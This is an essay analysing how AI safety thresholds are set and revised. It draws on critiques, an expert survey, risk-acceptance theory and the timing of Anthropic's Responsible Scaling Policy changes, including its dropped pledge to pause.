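Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that engineers in defence and nuclear power already had safety thresholds and methods for showing that a system met them, and that AI developers are replacing both with weaker ones. For example, one established scale grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, and its strictest level allows between 1 failure in 100,000 demands and 1 in 10,000. AI developers instead promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining a catastrophe.

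Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a target somebody has already set. Google DeepMind's framework described a target "set based on a safety case". A developer that works this way can use the same document to choose a standard and argue that it has met it.

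They blame this partly on the belief that the United States must adopt AI faster than China. They think this belief makes lower safety standards look patriotic, even though unreliable AI in weapons or power stations would weaken the country.

The charge is convincing for AI systems that control a reactor or choose military targets, because thresholds for such equipment existed before AI. It is less convincing for general-purpose assistants. No regulator had ever said how much help with biological weapons a chatbot may give, so developers set thresholds where none existed. Khlaaf and Myers West also credit the older American thresholds to broad democratic deliberation. That may be too generous, because Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mostly copied one another's numbers.

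### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. The survey invited 268 members of a network that advises the OECD on AI policy and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered 13 questions, including what qualities thresholds should have, how to justify them and what should happen when a system exceeds one. All questions were optional, and the later ones got 120 answers or fewer.

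| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last option got the lowest rating of all 98 statements, yet it is close to what happens now, since even laws such as California's SB 53 leave the thresholds to developers. The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Participants wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most exposed to the risk (1.04) or the general public (0.66). About a quarter of the participants were academics, which may have influenced that ranking.

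The participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46). But on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release, the average was 0.00, which could reflect either opposing views or general indifference. They agreed more that a developer should pause if its model crosses a "red line" (1.27), meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

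Opinions varied most on whether to define any thresholds by training compute. Participants from the private sector slightly opposed using compute to choose systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other participants favoured it (0.79). The private sector was also less keen on having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33 for the others).

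More surprisingly, participants outside the private sector agreed more strongly than those in it that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.46 against 0.67). One might expect the reverse if developers cited these limits mainly as an excuse. However, only about 25 participants worked in the private sector, and some of them may not have worked for AI developers.

The public consultation ran on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It asked six open questions, and 45 people responded, 26 of whom wanted compute thresholds to be used only alongside other kinds of threshold. Schuett and colleagues had advertised it in a blog post, by email and on LinkedIn, and the people who responded were not very typical of the public. Respondents recommended 79 publications and other resources, and 11 of them named the same specialist paper, by Koessler, Schuett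 and Anderljung. So the survey and the consultation provide little evidence of what affected people would accept. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good tool, so the questions may have implied that they are.

### Experts for the estimate, the public for the limit

A popular view is that experts should estimate how large a risk is and a public body should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when technical experts also decide how much risk to accept.

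This division is attractive because each side does what it is qualified to do. An engineer knows more than a minister about how often pumps fail, but has no special authority on how many deaths a power station may cause. The division also stops a developer from choosing both the risk estimate and the limit, which would let the developer approve almost anything.

Starr did not quite keep to it himself when he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, reasoning that people normally accept risks of that size in daily life. Many experts would reject this reasoning. In the survey, basing limits on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities averaged −0.02, while expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6.

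The more serious objection is that estimates already contain choices about which errors to risk, as Rudner and Douglas argued about science in general. In the power-plant example, a limit of one added attack per 1,000 years gave a capability threshold of 3 per cent. If the experts thought attempts could be ten times as common as they had estimated, and reported the higher figure as a precaution, the threshold would fall to 1.2 per cent. The government would get the same threshold by keeping the original estimate and tightening its limit to one added attack per 10,000 years.

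If both sides are cautious without telling each other, the effects multiply. The original threshold allowed AI to raise an attacker's success rate by 2 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 3. Together, the stricter limit and the higher estimate would allow an increase of only 0.02 points, a hundredfold safety margin that nobody chose. The effects would also multiply if both sides were optimistic.

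Even the unit of an estimate can contain a value judgement. Suppose one accident disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. An expert who reports the total number of days lost will give both the same score. On one of the two scales Starr described, each further day of a person's disability counts for more than the last, so the first accident is much worse. The expert has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to weigh every day equally. Participants at the AI Action Summit similarly worried that numerical thresholds can conceal how much they depend on values.

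The division can survive these objections if the public body also decides how to handle uncertainty. It could, for example, apply the limit to a figure that the experts think has only a 5 per cent chance of being too low. The experts would then report their whole range of estimates instead of choosing one cautious or optimistic figure. They would still have to make many smaller choices, such as what counts as an attempted attack. They can only disclose these choices and let another team try different ones.

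The body that sets the limit also needs information sent back to it, because it can't sensibly choose between one attack per 1,000 years and one per 10,000 without knowing the downsides of the stricter limit. The division therefore leaves facts and values mixed, but it makes clear who is responsible for the limit, which company frameworks often don't.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

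The experts in the survey also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47). Schuett and colleagues took this to mean that people should update thresholds often, though some participants may have understood it to mean the opposite, that thresholds should remain valid as technology changes. Anthropic's policy is an example of frequent updates.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped both that commitment and the cyber category.

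Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, the policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

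Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither covers the case of a careless competitor close behind, which may well be the most likely one. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause, because it fears leaving the lead to less careful developers.

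GovAI, a research organisation, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Critics were angry about its commitments. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke them, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was giving up the option to back out later. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter answers that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that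 the policy did bind the company in this way.

Anthropic was entitled to make the change because the warning was in the text. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one largely because rivals had made no similar pledge. People who relied on what employees told them have reason to trust the next pledge less.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

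A change to a safety threshold is a correction if it makes the threshold fit the danger better, and a retreat if it only makes the threshold easier to comply with. Companies give reasons for both, so outsiders need more than the stated reasons to tell which one a change is.

One is to ask whether the reason was known before the result. Someone who finds a fault in a threshold only after a model has come close to it may have gone looking for one, as economists with a p-value of 0.15 seem to look for a better analysis. Several of Anthropic's changes came at awkward moments:

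| Change | What happened around that time |
|---|---|
| October 2024: the interval between full evaluations rises from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late |
| May 2025: a security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later |
| February 2026: the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work disappears | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that this threshold was getting harder to rule out |
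| May 2026: the upper weapons threshold gets a new wording | The *System card* for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared two days later |

This pattern is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any date is close to a release, and people often discover that a rule is badly worded only when they try to apply it. Anthropic also reported the late evaluations itself and explained that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It matters more whether the company would have made the same change if the result had been convenient, and outsiders can judge that only if the company wrote down its doubts about the threshold beforehand.

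It also matters whether the new wording corresponds more closely to the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for the pace of AI research, so that a steady pace no longer meets it even if progress would have slowed without AI's help. This makes sense if the danger is that progress accelerates and leaves less time to prepare. Anthropic admitted in the same update that it has found this threshold hard to define in a way it can apply.

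The removal of the cyber category does badly on this test. Anthropic gave no reason for it when announcing version 3.0, and two months later it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

The new weapons wording is harder to judge because it is stricter in one way and laxer in another. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, but a model now has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that made such a specialist's work much faster without replacing them could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the new version better fits the threat it has in mind, which is plausible if a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle. But *RSP v3.3 CB-2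 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change by ConductAtlas, reports that Anthropic calls it a clarification, and the new wording could change which models cross the threshold, which a clarification shouldn't do.

A threshold is less likely to be loosened if someone with no stake in the result has to approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. No outsider has to agree, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Britain's nuclear regulator put its proposed new levels out for consultation before adopting them. Consulting on every change to an AI policy would be too slow, but a company could be allowed to tighten a threshold at once and required to give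 notice, or get outside approval, before loosening one.

The easiest safeguard when a threshold is reworded is to publish the verdict under both the old and the new wording, much as METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's result under three scoring rules. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its lower weapons threshold but not the upper one. That verdict uses the new wording and doesn't by itself show whether the model would also have stayed below the old threshold. One more sentence in each system card would be enough to report this, at least until readers have had time to judge the new wording.
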